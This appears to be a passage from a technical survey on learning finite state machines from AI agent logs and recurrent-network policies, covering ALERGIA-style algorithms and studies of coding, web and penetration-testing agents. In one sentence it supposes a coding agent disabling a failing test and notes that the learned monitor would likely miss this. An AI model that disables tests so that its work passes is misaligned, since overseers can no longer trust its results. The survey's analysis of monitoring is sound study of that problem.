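Each machine has its own rule for which histories are equivalent, so the three can differ in size. ALERGIA learns the joint machine when run on a sequence of actions and observations.

### A joint machine with six states

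Suppose a coding agent works on a program with two bugs. At each step it either edits the code, which removes one bug if any are left, or leaves the code alone. It then runs the tests and sees a pass or a fail. The tests are unreliable and pass with probability 0.2 if two bugs remain, 0.5 if one remains and 0.9 if none do. The agent edits 30% of the time until it sees its first failure, and 80% of the time from then on. A time limit ends the episode, so we leave out the stopping probabilities.

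The environment has three states (the number of bugs left) and the agent has two (whether it has seen a failure). Together they have six:

| Joint state | Bugs left | Failure seen | Next action is an edit | Pass after a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | no | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |

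All six combinations can occur and no two rows have the same probabilities, so the minimal joint machine has six states. It would have fewer if the tests always failed while a bug remained and always passed otherwise. The agent would then see a failure at its first step, whatever it did, so the "no failure" states with one bug or none could never occur, which leaves four joint states.

To get the agent's own machine, we treat observations as inputs and actions as outputs, then compare states by how likely the agent's actions are given the results it receives. Take the future "edit, fail, edit, pass". From state 1, the agent's choices contribute 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the test results contribute 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the future has probability 0.108. From state 2, the agent's choices again contribute 0.24, but the test results contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the probability is 0.0216. The joint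 machine must separate the two states because the test results differ, although the agent behaves identically in both.

We can merge joint states if the agent's part is the same for every sequence of results. Sorting by the probability of an edit gives two groups, states 1 to 3 and states 4 to 6. The states in the first group stay together after a pass and all move to the second group after a fail. The agent never leaves the second group. Neither group has to be split, so the agent's machine has two states. If we sort by the last column instead, the same procedure gives the environment's three states.

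Baltieri and colleagues prove that this kind of merging always works if we consider only inputs that can occur in the interaction. The resulting machine has at most one more state than the joint machine, a sink for inputs that never occur. Without the restriction to possible inputs, a machine for one side can be far larger than the joint machine. In their example, the environment holds a hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and each observation is an unreliable reading of it. An agent that kept leaving the bit alone would collect more and more evidence about it, so the environment's full machine has infinitely many states. The example's agent never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, and the joint machine has only five states.

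The advantage of the agent's machine is that it doesn't depend on one particular environment. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) makes the general point that states defined by the response to given inputs belong to the system itself, whereas states defined by the joint future of inputs and outputs also depend on a particular source of inputs. For a language-model agent, "the agent" here includes the software around the model, which can force or forbid some actions.

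### Learning the agent's machine directly

Merging the states of a joint machine is exact only if its probabilities are exact. With estimated probabilities, it is simpler to learn the agent's machine directly from the log. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* introduced IOALERGIA, which builds a prefix tree of alternating inputs and outputs. It then applies ALERGIA's threshold separately for each input, so differences in how often the inputs occur do not prevent two nodes from merging. IOALERGIA was designed to model machines operated by a user, but we can apply it to an agent by treating observations as inputs and actions as outputs.

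In the example, the agent's two memory states can be told apart only after a pass, when the agent edits 30% of the time in one state and 80% in the other. After a fail, it edits 80% of the time whether or not it had seen a failure before.

IOALERGIA attaches each output to a state, as a Moore machine does, and never merges nodes with different outputs. Its model of this agent would therefore need four states plus a start state, because each memory state appears once after an edit and once after a rerun. A stochastic Mealy machine needs only two because it puts outputs on the transitions. The AALpy library can learn both kinds, and von Berg and Aichernig describe a single setting that switches between Moore and Mealy behaviour.

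IOALERGIA came close to the true structure of a simulated slot machine with moderate amounts of data. The player chose which reel to spin, and the true machine for four spins had 437 states. IOALERGIA found 436 states from 5,832 logged games and all 437 from 23,246. The player chose every action with equal probability, so each state received every input, but an agent's environment rarely supplies observations so evenly.

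Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) learned agent-only machines for trained recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it after every observation. Hudák and colleagues logged observations and actions in seven planning tasks and learned stochastic Mealy machines with a variant of ALERGIA. They used a chi-squared test instead of Hoeffding's inequality because it separates states better, although it produces slightly larger machines.

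The machines averaged between 4 and 20 states, depending on the task. A second method trained a small network with a fixed number of discrete memory states to imitate the original network, and it needed only 3 states in every task. In a maze task, the original network scored 8.86, the 20-state machine 8.52 and the 3-state machine 8.54. The second method lets the user set the number of states and allows random memory updates, so its machines are not directly comparable with the first method's. Still, the difference in size shows that the number of states depends on the method as well as the agent. Machines with similar scores may also choose different actions.

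### When the agent has a private memory

The theorem about learning the minimal machine with AdaCT-H assumes that the logging policy is regular. Cipollone and colleagues call a policy regular if it chooses actions with the same probabilities after any two histories that lead to the same state of the environment. Under a regular policy, two such histories also have the same distribution of futures, so the classes of equivalent histories can match the environment's states.

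The coding agent's policy is not regular. The histories "edit, pass" and "edit, fail" both leave one bug, but the agent edits next with probability 0.3 after the first and 0.8 after the second. With enough data, AdaCT-H puts these histories in separate states and returns a machine with more states than the environment has. This larger machine is still usable for planning because each state determines the number of bugs, but it isn't the minimal machine of the environment that the theorem guarantees.

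We can restore the argument by including the agent's memory in the state. If a state is a number of bugs together with whether the agent has seen a failure, the agent's choices depend only on the state, and the theorem applies to this larger machine. The repair makes learning more expensive in several ways:

- **Q** is multiplied by up to the number of memory states. This has little effect on the number of episodes.
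- **d_min** falls because the memory states share the visits to each state of the environment. After one step, two bugs remain in 70% of episodes. This splits into 56% with a failure seen and 14% without.
- **μ** may fall because there are more pairs of states to separate. Two states with the same number of bugs differ only through the agent's choices, and if the agent edited 30% of the time in one and 32% in the other, they would be hard to tell apart.

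Suppose the memory divides the visits to the rarest pair 90 to 10 and halves μ from 0.2 to 0.1. Then d_min falls by a factor of 10 and μ² by a factor of 4, so the corrected bound requires a log 40 times as long. If Q also doubles in the earlier example with ten states, the requirement rises from 2.1 million episodes to about 85 million. To recover the environment completely, the agent must also try every action in each of the larger states.

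All this works only if the logged events determine the agent's memory. If the agent chooses between two strategies by an unrecorded coin toss, the number of classes can again be infinite. The choice of alphabet can also hide memory. For example, an agent that rereads its own edits may act on their content, but a log that records only the symbol "edit" omits that content.

IOALERGIA can miss hidden memory, as it did with a second slot machine in its experiments. This machine's middle reel had two kinds of bar that looked the same in the log but affected the odds on the other reels differently. The true machine had 510 states for four spins, but IOALERGIA found 437, the same number as for the ordinary machine. When the first two reels showed bars, the probability of a third bar was 0.30 with one kind and 0.05 with the other, while the learned machine gave a single value of 0.07. Hidden memory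 can also make the learned machine larger than the true one. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) notes that IOALERGIA's deterministic approximation of a non-deterministic process often has more states than the process itself.

Some agents need more than a finite memory. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by the memory their control program can use. If the memory is bounded, the set of possible logs is a regular language, which a finite automaton can recognise. An agent that calls sub-agents and returns from them in strict order can produce a context-free language, which may require an unlimited stack. If the agent can read and write without limit, the set of possible logs can be as complex as the output of any computer program. Limiting the length of episodes makes the number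 of classes of histories finite again, but there can be nearly as many classes as histories.

### Inputs and changes that the log does not cover

A log contains no evidence about how the agent would respond to observations it never received. IOALERGIA fills these gaps by default, because its test counts two nodes as compatible for an input if either node never received that input.

Suppose the tests in the example are reliable, so the first result after the agent's first edit is a fail in every logged episode. The agent responds to this fail exactly as it does to later ones, so IOALERGIA merges the agent's two memory states. The learned machine then predicts that an agent whose first result is a pass will edit 80% of the time, although the real agent would do so 30% of the time.

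The restricted machine of Baltieri and colleagues makes the gap more explicit by sending the missing input to the sink. It can have more states than the agent because it separates histories after which different observations are possible. IOALERGIA users can get some of the same benefit by keeping the counts for each input and omitting transitions with a count of zero.

The environment may also change after the log ends. In the original example with unreliable tests, the agent's second action is an edit in about 66% of episodes. If the same agent moves to a project without bugs, where the tests pass 90% of the time, this falls to 35%. The old joint machine still predicts 66%. The agent's own machine correctly predicts 35% if we combine it with the new pass rates, because the agent still responds to a pass and to a fail in the same way.

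This calculation works only if the log includes everything that affected the agent's choices. Suppose users often sent an unlogged warning when the tests failed, and the agent started editing because of the warning. The log would show more edits after failures, even though a failure without a warning might have no effect on the agent.

If the agent changes, for example because its developers replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions, the machine that describes its behaviour may no longer apply. The machine that describes its environment remains valid, but only for actions the old agent tried.

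### Do the states match anything inside the agent?

A recurrent network is in one sense already a state machine because, as *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out, a network that runs at fixed numerical precision has finitely many hidden states. But a hidden state of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values, so researchers have looked for smaller machines in the values the network actually uses.

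Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for networks trained to play six Atari video games. They trained a second network to compress each hidden state into a short code of −1s, 0s and 1s and to reconstruct the hidden state from it. They did the same for the observations and inserted both compressors into the original network. Each code that occurred during play became one state of a Moore machine, which they then minimised. Four of the games gave these results, with ranges over four code sizes:

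| Game | States before minimising | States after | Network's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 | 60 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

The Breakout machines lost about half the score because they did not press the button needed to continue after clearing the first board. Koul and colleagues attribute this to poor reconstruction of rarely visited hidden states.

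They also used the small machines to explain how the networks played. In the Pong machine, each observation led to the same next state whatever the current state was, so they concluded that the network needed no memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation symbol, so it produced a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that minimising had hidden important structure. The minimal Pong machine merged game situations that looked quite different to a person. They went back to the large machines and collapsed only the stretches without a choice, keeping the points where the next state depended on the screen. They then removed branches at these points one at a time, ran the machine again after each removal, and kept the removal if the score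 did not drop noticeably.

In Pong, the machine selected one of three loops once per round, depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. With only one loop left, it still scored 21. In all seven Atari games in the study, every such choice could be removed without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine had 102 choices before pruning and none afterwards.

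One analysis suggested that Pong needs only the current screen, while the other produced a player that ignores the screen and scores just as well. Both are possible because the games were deterministic: the same actions always led to the same screens, so a player could rely either on the screen or on its place in a fixed sequence. Observations mattered more when the environment was random. In a spacecraft-landing task, 184 and 230 choices remained in the two machines after pruning. For random versions of the Atari games, the method often produced large machines whose states hardly overlapped between episodes.

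A smaller example shows why we cannot use a log to choose between such explanations. A lamp alternates between red and green. One agent moves left when it sees red and right when it sees green. Another ignores the lamp and alternates between left and right. Their logs are identical, and so are the joint machines learned from them. The agents would act differently if the lamp showed red twice in a row, but it never does.

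Two agents can also respond identically to every possible input and still work differently inside. Suppose both submit only after an even number of tests. One could keep a single bit and flip it after each test, while the other could store the full count and check whether it is even. The minimal machine has two states for both.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, observed something similar in trained networks. They trained recurrent networks to recognise the seven Tomita languages, a standard test set, until the networks made no errors on held-out strings. They then sampled 300 short strings, had the network label every prefix as accepted or rejected, and built a prefix tree. Two nodes could merge if their labels agreed and the cosine similarity of their hidden states, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was above 0.99.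 Finally, they minimised the resulting automaton.

The method recovered the exact automaton from all five samples of strings for six of the seven languages. For the seventh, it recovered the automaton from three of the five samples, with an average accuracy of 99.62%. A standard clustering method did as well on those six languages but was only 57% accurate on the seventh.

Merrill and Tsilivis also compared the same network after 2 and 20 passes through its training data. It recognised its language perfectly both times, but the method needed far fewer strings to find the right automaton from the longer-trained version. For most of the languages, the number of states before minimising also tended to fall as training continued. The network's internal organisation was therefore changing while its behaviour stayed the same, and a machine learned from behaviour alone could not have shown this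 change.

Later work also extracts machines from hidden states. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It starts with a separate machine state for every hidden state, and merges two of them when the network's representations coincide. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) learns Mealy machines from recordings of robots at work. But it trains a new recurrent network to summarise the histories, so the states it finds belong to that network and may not match anything in the controller that produced the recordings.

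If we already know the state machine that a task requires, we can test whether a network's hidden state contains the machine's current state. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) trained a linear classifier to do this on data from 2,048 runs. On held-out data, the classifier identified the state correctly more than 99.5% of the time in two tasks with a four-legged robot. In a grid world it averaged 94%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. High accuracy was expected because the classifier read the part of the system that was trained to predict. A network trained only for reward may not represent the state as clearly, and the experiments in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) are designed to separate reward from state.

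Even a perfect classifier shows only that the network contains the information. To test whether the agent uses it, we could replace the hidden state after one history with the hidden state after another and check whether the agent's next actions change as the machine predicts.

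## What have state machines learned from language-model agents shown?

Researchers have learned state machines from the logs of agents that write code, browse the web, answer customers and test computer security. The machines help predict which runs will fail, and one study used them to pass a strong model's approach on to weaker models. They are weaker evidence about the agents' true states, because the learned states depend heavily on how the researchers turned the log text into symbols, and many of the logs are small.

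### From text and tool calls to symbols

A state machine needs a finite alphabet, but most of a language-model agent's log is free text. Two runs rarely contain the same tool output, so unless we group events, almost every one would be a new symbol and we could not compare histories.

Cho and colleagues write extraction rules for each dataset. A rule checks first for the name of a tool the agent called, then for an action tag, then for a command in a code block. If it finds none of these, the symbol is the sender's role plus the type of content. For 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, they sorted 175 different commands into a few groups, such as search, edit and submit, and ended up with 24 symbols.

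Rules give the same result every time, but someone who knows the log format has to write them, and they miss some unusual cases. Only 7 of the 24 SWE-agent symbols are common. When Cho and colleagues built separate machines from successful and failed runs, 16 states appeared only in the machine for failures. All 16 came from rare variants in how the rules parsed tool output, though a reader could easily mistake them for 16 ways of failing.

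In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a language model to do the grouping. The model reads the runs in batches, proposes categories for actions and results, and merges those with similar meanings. It then goes through each run again and gives every step an action label and a result label. This works for tasks that nobody has written rules for. But the result label also includes the labelling model's judgement of how useful the output was, for example whether it revealed a weakness. The agent itself may not have noticed that weakness.

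Labelling errors can also make an agent appear to do things it never did. Suppose a labeller mistakes 5% of the edit-test-submit agent's tests for edits. It will mislabel every test in about 3% of episodes, and in those episodes the agent will appear to have submitted untested code.

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, learn the grouping from the log itself. At each tool call they save a snapshot of selected variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. A decision tree sorts the snapshots by yes-or-no questions, and each leaf of the tree becomes a state. The tree chooses the question with the highest information gain, which is the amount by which the answer reduces the entropy H of the next action:

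gain = H(next action) − [share of yes × H(next action | yes) + share of no × H(next action | no)]

For the edit-test-submit agent, the next action has an entropy of 1.43 bits. Splitting on whether the agent has run the tests yet reduces this entropy by 0.17 bits, while splitting on whether its last action was an edit reduces it by only 0.001. The tree would therefore produce the right two states if the developers had saved a variable recording whether the agent has run the tests.

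The method evaluates a question only by how well its answer helps predict the next action. Suppose an agent always writes a note after a test, then submits or edits depending on the result. Right after the test, the next action is a note either way, so asking about the result doesn't improve the prediction, and the tree merges the two histories.

Koohestani and colleagues tried their prototype on 1,000 ordinary runs of randomised file operations and 1,000 runs with planted anomalies. It detected unusually long or short runs and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but it raised many false alarms about the ratios. They suspect that some states cover too many different situations, and they plan to split such states automatically.

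### Alphabets that are too coarse or too fine

If a log records both edits and tests as "tool call", the probability that the edit-test-submit agent submits next is 0 at the start, 0.12 after one call, 0.18 after two and 0.21 after three. It approaches 0.30 without reaching it, because each additional call makes it more likely that the agent has run a test. No two histories are equivalent any longer, so no finite state machine can represent the agent, even though it has only two states.

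Replay fitness, the usual check, does not reveal this kind of loss. It is the average share of an episode's events for which the machine has a matching transition. When Cho and colleagues reduced the SWE-agent alphabet to two symbols, one for each sender, fitness was still 1.000. Failure prediction was more sensitive. On four datasets, the usual alphabet scored 0.05 to 0.20 higher than one that recorded only the sender and had at most three symbols, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

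A finer alphabet spreads the same log over more histories. If we split "edit", which begins 60% of episodes, into ten equally common kinds of edit, each kind begins 6%. At α = 0.05, ALERGIA then needs about 660 episodes instead of 170 before the expected gap between one of these histories and "test" reaches its threshold. After two edits there are 100 histories, and the number of episodes needed rises from about 220 to 6,800. With less data, ALERGIA merges the histories by default.

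The number of label pairs in *ATLAS* can grow in the same way. Ten action categories and ten result categories allow up to 100 symbols.

### One state for every last event

Cho and colleagues build machines with a start state and one state for each possible last event, which gives between 7 and 43 states on the twelve datasets. The construction takes at most about a tenth of a second, has no parameters to tune, and gave the same number of states on five random splits of the data. Replay fitness on held-out episodes was at least 0.997.

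A machine can easily achieve high fitness by accepting too much. EDSM, which had no rejected strings to learn from, merged everything into a single state with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues therefore also replayed false episodes. Their machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real episodes with the events shuffled, but only 61% to 98% of episodes with a single event deleted, depending on the dataset. The machines check only whether each event may follow the one before, so they accept any sequence made up of pairs of adjacent events seen in training.

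They also ran ALERGIA on the same data:

| Dataset | Task | Episodes | States: last event | States: ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | web navigation | 500 | 8 | 8 |
| ATBench | safety benchmark | 1,000 | 15 | 15 |
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 75 |
| SWE-agent | fixing code | 2,000 | 25 | 35 |
| AgentNet | desktop software | 5,000 | 25 | 45 |
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 7 | 24 |
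| WebArena | web navigation | 8,337 | 25 | 149 |

Cho and colleagues treat ALERGIA's larger machines as a drawback. They explain that, with more data, ALERGIA splits states that have the same structure but different probabilities. However, the minimal machine also has to separate histories with different probabilities, because they are not equivalent. Some of the extra states may therefore represent memory that the last event does not capture. Others may be false splits, which keep appearing as a log grows if the significance level is fixed.

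ALERGIA also could not find a machine smaller than the last-event machine, because Cho and colleagues ran it in a mode that labels every state with its latest event and never merges states with different labels. That mode can split the last-event machine's states but cannot join them, so ALERGIA could not return the two-state machine of the edit-test-submit agent.

The comparison with RPNI is less informative. Cho and colleagues report machines 15 to 3,036 times smaller than RPNI's, which had 382 to 63,897 states. Without rejected strings, standard RPNI would merge everything into one state, but the version in this study left most of the prefix tree unmerged and hit a two-minute time limit on most datasets.

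### What 693 episodes guarantee

Cho and colleagues prove a bound on the number of episodes their method needs. Suppose a transition appears in an episode with probability p. The chance that it is missing from N independent episodes is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). If the machine has r transitions and each appears with probability at least p_min, the chance that any of them is missing is at most

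r · e^(−N · p_min)

To keep this below δ, we need

N ≥ (1/p_min) · ln(r/δ)

For SWE-agent, they use r = 51, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 episodes.

The estimate of p_min = 0.01 may be too high. New SWE-agent commands kept appearing until about episode 1,200. If every transition occurred in at least 1% of runs, new commands would be unlikely after episode 693. With p_min = 0.001, the bound rises to about 6,900 episodes.

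The proof also leaves out the algorithm's last step, which deletes any transition that occurred exactly once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state. Seeing every transition once is therefore not enough, and making sure that each occurs at least twice takes about 930 episodes with the same numbers. The deletion also matters for safety, because if a coding agent disabled a failing test once in 2,000 runs, the finished machine would usually omit the transition that led to it.

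Even with these corrections, the bound concerns only transition coverage. The states are fixed in advance, one for each symbol, so the algorithm doesn't need to test whether two histories are equivalent. The formula therefore omits the distinguishability μ, which is central to the theorems about the minimal machine.

For example, the edit-test-submit agent's log contains eight kinds of transition, counting the first event and the submission. The rarest is a test directly after another test, which occurs in 25% of episodes. If we ignore the deletion step, the bound is 4 × ln(160), so after about 21 episodes we can be 95% sure that the last-event machine is complete. But even the complete machine accepts episodes in which the agent submits untested code. ALERGIA needs about 290 episodes to separate "edit" from "test" reliably.

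Cho and colleagues called the machine "provably minimal" in their ICML 2026 abstract and "compact" in the later version of the paper. "Compact" is more accurate, because the last-event machine of the edit-test-submit agent has three states where two are enough.

### What the last event leaves out

A bigram model is a table of how often each event follows each other event. For prediction, the last-event machine is essentially this table drawn as a graph. Its predictions match the bigram model's to within 0.0009 bits per event on all twelve datasets.

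Such a table can still be useful. Cho and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to predict the next event in customer-service runs from a retail benchmark. It was right 27.6% of the time when it saw only the run so far. Accuracy rose to 52.2% with a description of the whole machine, and to 65.1% with a shorter format containing only the likely next events and 15 common continuations. An existing method that supplies typical successful workflows scored 52.9%. The shorter format beat that method on all eight datasets tested, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points.

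There is clear evidence that SWE-agent's next event depends on more than the one before it. The entropy of the next event is 2.16 bits without context, 1.06 bits given the previous event, and 0.80 bits given the previous two. If the last event determined the state, also knowing the event before it would not lower the entropy. A predictor that used the previous seven events also reduced the prediction error from 1.07 to 0.69 bits per event.

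*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proposes a formal check for this problem. Its method, TraceToChain, describes each step of a run by features such as the tool type and error code, and groups similar steps into clusters. It then fits a Markov chain, in which the next cluster depends only on the current one and every run ends in success or failure. Before using the chain, it performs two tests:

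- It compares the chain with one that remembers two steps, using AIC, and rejects the simpler chain if the longer memory fits better.
- It compares the number of steps to success in the log with the number the chain predicts.

The first test, AIC, was essential. On all 15 artificial logs from a process with a two-step memory, the timing test wrongly accepted a one-step chain and AIC rejected it. The combined check accepted the one-step chain on all 30 logs that one had actually generated.

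For the edit-test-submit agent, a model that remembers two events has eight more free probabilities than a model that remembers one, and it improves the log-likelihood by about 0.17 per episode. AIC therefore rejects the one-event model once there are about 50 episodes. Switching to the two-event model does not solve the problem, however, because no fixed number of remembered events is enough for this agent.

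The SWE-agent log would probably fail the same test. It has roughly 110,000 events, and saving 0.26 bits on each raises the log-likelihood by about 20,000. The longer memory adds fewer than 13,000 probabilities, even if we count every possible pair of the log's 24 symbols as a separate context.

TraceToChain has so far been validated only on artificial data. Tran-Truong and Le generated 400 runs for each of seven imitation agent frameworks, fitted the chain to half of them, and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was never off by more than 0.053. But a true Markov chain generated the runs, and Tran-Truong and Le state that the result does not prove that real agents behave like one.

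### Predicting which runs fail

Cho and colleagues measure failure prediction by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The classifier uses each state's visit count, message length and error rate, and several measures of how improbable the run was. On held-out runs it scored 0.941 for telecom customer service, 0.903 for WebArena, 0.799 for SWE-agent and 0.774 for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

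Most of this predictive power seems to come from simple counts. In a separate comparison on the telecom data, a small neural network scored 0.962 with only event counts, run length and entropy, and 0.969 with the features for each state. For SWE-agent, a simpler classifier scored 0.793 with sequence statistics and 0.813 with the state features, although the state features also included message lengths and errors.

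The same features worked worse with ALERGIA's machines on eight of nine datasets. On the telecom data, for example, the cross-validated score fell from 0.923 to 0.748. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of states, which leaves fewer observations per state. A machine that captures more of the agent's memory can therefore give worse predictions when the log is small.

They also simulated a monitor that follows a run as it happens and raises an alarm when the agent keeps returning to the same states. On SWE-agent, it raised the alarm on average 32% of the way through a run, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. However, 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise and would have caught every failure. A stricter threshold was more informative because it produced no false alarms, though it caught only 11.3% of the failures.

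### Twenty runs per task in *ATLAS*

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied an agent that tests computer security. The agent had to gain administrator rights on 12 practice computers with deliberate weaknesses. For each computer, they recorded 20 runs of at most 20 turns with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, labelled the steps as described above, and ran ALERGIA on the labelled runs.

The machines for two of the tasks had 57 and 41 states, too many to read easily, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven. For the first, they kept only the states on the shortest paths to success. For the second, they kept the most probable transitions out of each state, dropped states that could not lead to success, and combined states that formed loops. One combined state contained 11 of the original ones, which hid the step in which the agent read a file important for success.

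The full machines were learned from little data. Twenty runs of 20 turns give at most 400 steps, or about seven for each of the 57 states. With so few visits, ALERGIA cannot separate two states by their frequencies at α = 0.05. Even if every run visited both states once, their frequencies would have to differ by 0.61. ALERGIA also keeps states with different labels separate, so much of the structure probably comes from the labelling rather than from evidence that the agent behaved differently.

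The probabilities are also imprecise. In one simple task, after discovering the weakness, the agent succeeded immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the rest. If all 20 runs reached that point, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% figure is about 12% to 54%.

A machine learned from 20 runs may miss rare behaviour. Something the agent does in one run out of ten has a 12% chance of not appearing in any of them. A machine with 57 states has at least 56 transitions, and the coverage bound guarantees a 95% chance of seeing them all in 20 runs only if each occurs in at least 35% of runs.

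Despite these limits, the machines contained enough information to help weaker models. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave advice based on them to two small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and let each attempt every task five times. The advice took four forms:

| Advice from the learned machine | 8B model: successes in 60 | 14B model: successes in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| The most common steps to success | 1 | 7 |
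| A short strategy written by a larger model | 5 | 7 |
| A longer guide written by a larger model | 5 | 13 |
| One suggestion at a time | 17 | 23 |

In the last condition, a program tracked the current state in the learned machine. It suggested one action, had the small model classify the result, and moved to the next state. With this help, the 14B model solved 6 of the 12 tasks at least once. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues observed that small models lose their place in a longer plan, and the program prevented this.

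The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to tell how much of it depends on the learned states, because the program also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends. No condition offered step-by-step suggestions from a simpler source, such as a table of which step usually follows which. The advice for each computer came from runs on the same computer, so the experiment did not test whether a learned state machine helps with a new task.

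### State machines for written reasoning

The same approach can describe the text a model writes while it reasons. In *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025) defined six states by hand: setting up the problem, deducing, trying another strategy, expressing uncertainty, going back, and concluding. They used GPT-4o-mini to assign one of these states to every sentence and every paragraph that three open models wrote on mathematics and science questions, then counted how often each state followed each of the others.

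On the mathematics problems, longer sequences were associated with higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for example, answered 83.3% of them correctly with an average of 226 labelled sentences. This association was weaker on questions that required scientific knowledge. The more accurate models also tended to mix steady deduction with doubt and occasional backtracking, while less accurate ones explored less and finished early.

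Shahariar and colleagues use the labels as states, so they can compare how often models move between states but cannot discover one that nobody defined. The annotation rules also determine some of the machine's structure. They allowed setting up only at the beginning and concluding only at the end, so the machine would have this structure for any model. The researchers say they model the text a language model produces and make no claims about its internal mechanisms.

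### Does the surrounding software matter more than the model?

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a software wrapper, which provides the tools, returns their results and controls the order of turns. Cho and colleagues conclude that, within the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, the wrapper shapes the state machine's structure more than the language model does. Their main evidence is that one state machine, built from the runs of four language models, replays each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000.

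That result is not very surprising, because the machine contains nearly every pair of consecutive events that any of the four models produced, so it is almost certain to replay their runs. A machine built from the pooled runs of one agent that always tests before submitting and another that never tests would also replay both agents' runs perfectly.

A better test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Fitness in this test averaged 0.962 for airline customers, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models share most but not all of their transitions.

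Some of this agreement follows from the method. All four models had the same tools, and the symbols are mostly tool names, so the machines were bound to have nearly the same states. The wrapper also forces many of the transitions. For example, an order lookup is always followed by the tool's reply. Koohestani and colleagues' theoretical work on agents as automata similarly describes the model as choosing only among the actions that the architecture permits. A transition may therefore be missing because the software rules it out, rather than because of how the model behaves.

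The models differ more in how often they take each transition, which replay fitness does not measure. Failure predictors had an average AUROC of 0.877 on runs of the model they were trained on and 0.786 on runs of the other models. For airline customers, the average fell from 0.926 to 0.773, and the AUROC for the worst pair of models was 0.56, only slightly better than guessing.

The evidence suggests that different models produce similar sequences of events when they use the same tools for the same tasks. To show that the wrapper matters more than the model, we would also have to run the same model on the same tasks in different wrappers, using an event alphabet that suits all of them. The case for the wrapper would be much stronger if changing it altered the transition probabilities more than changing the model did.
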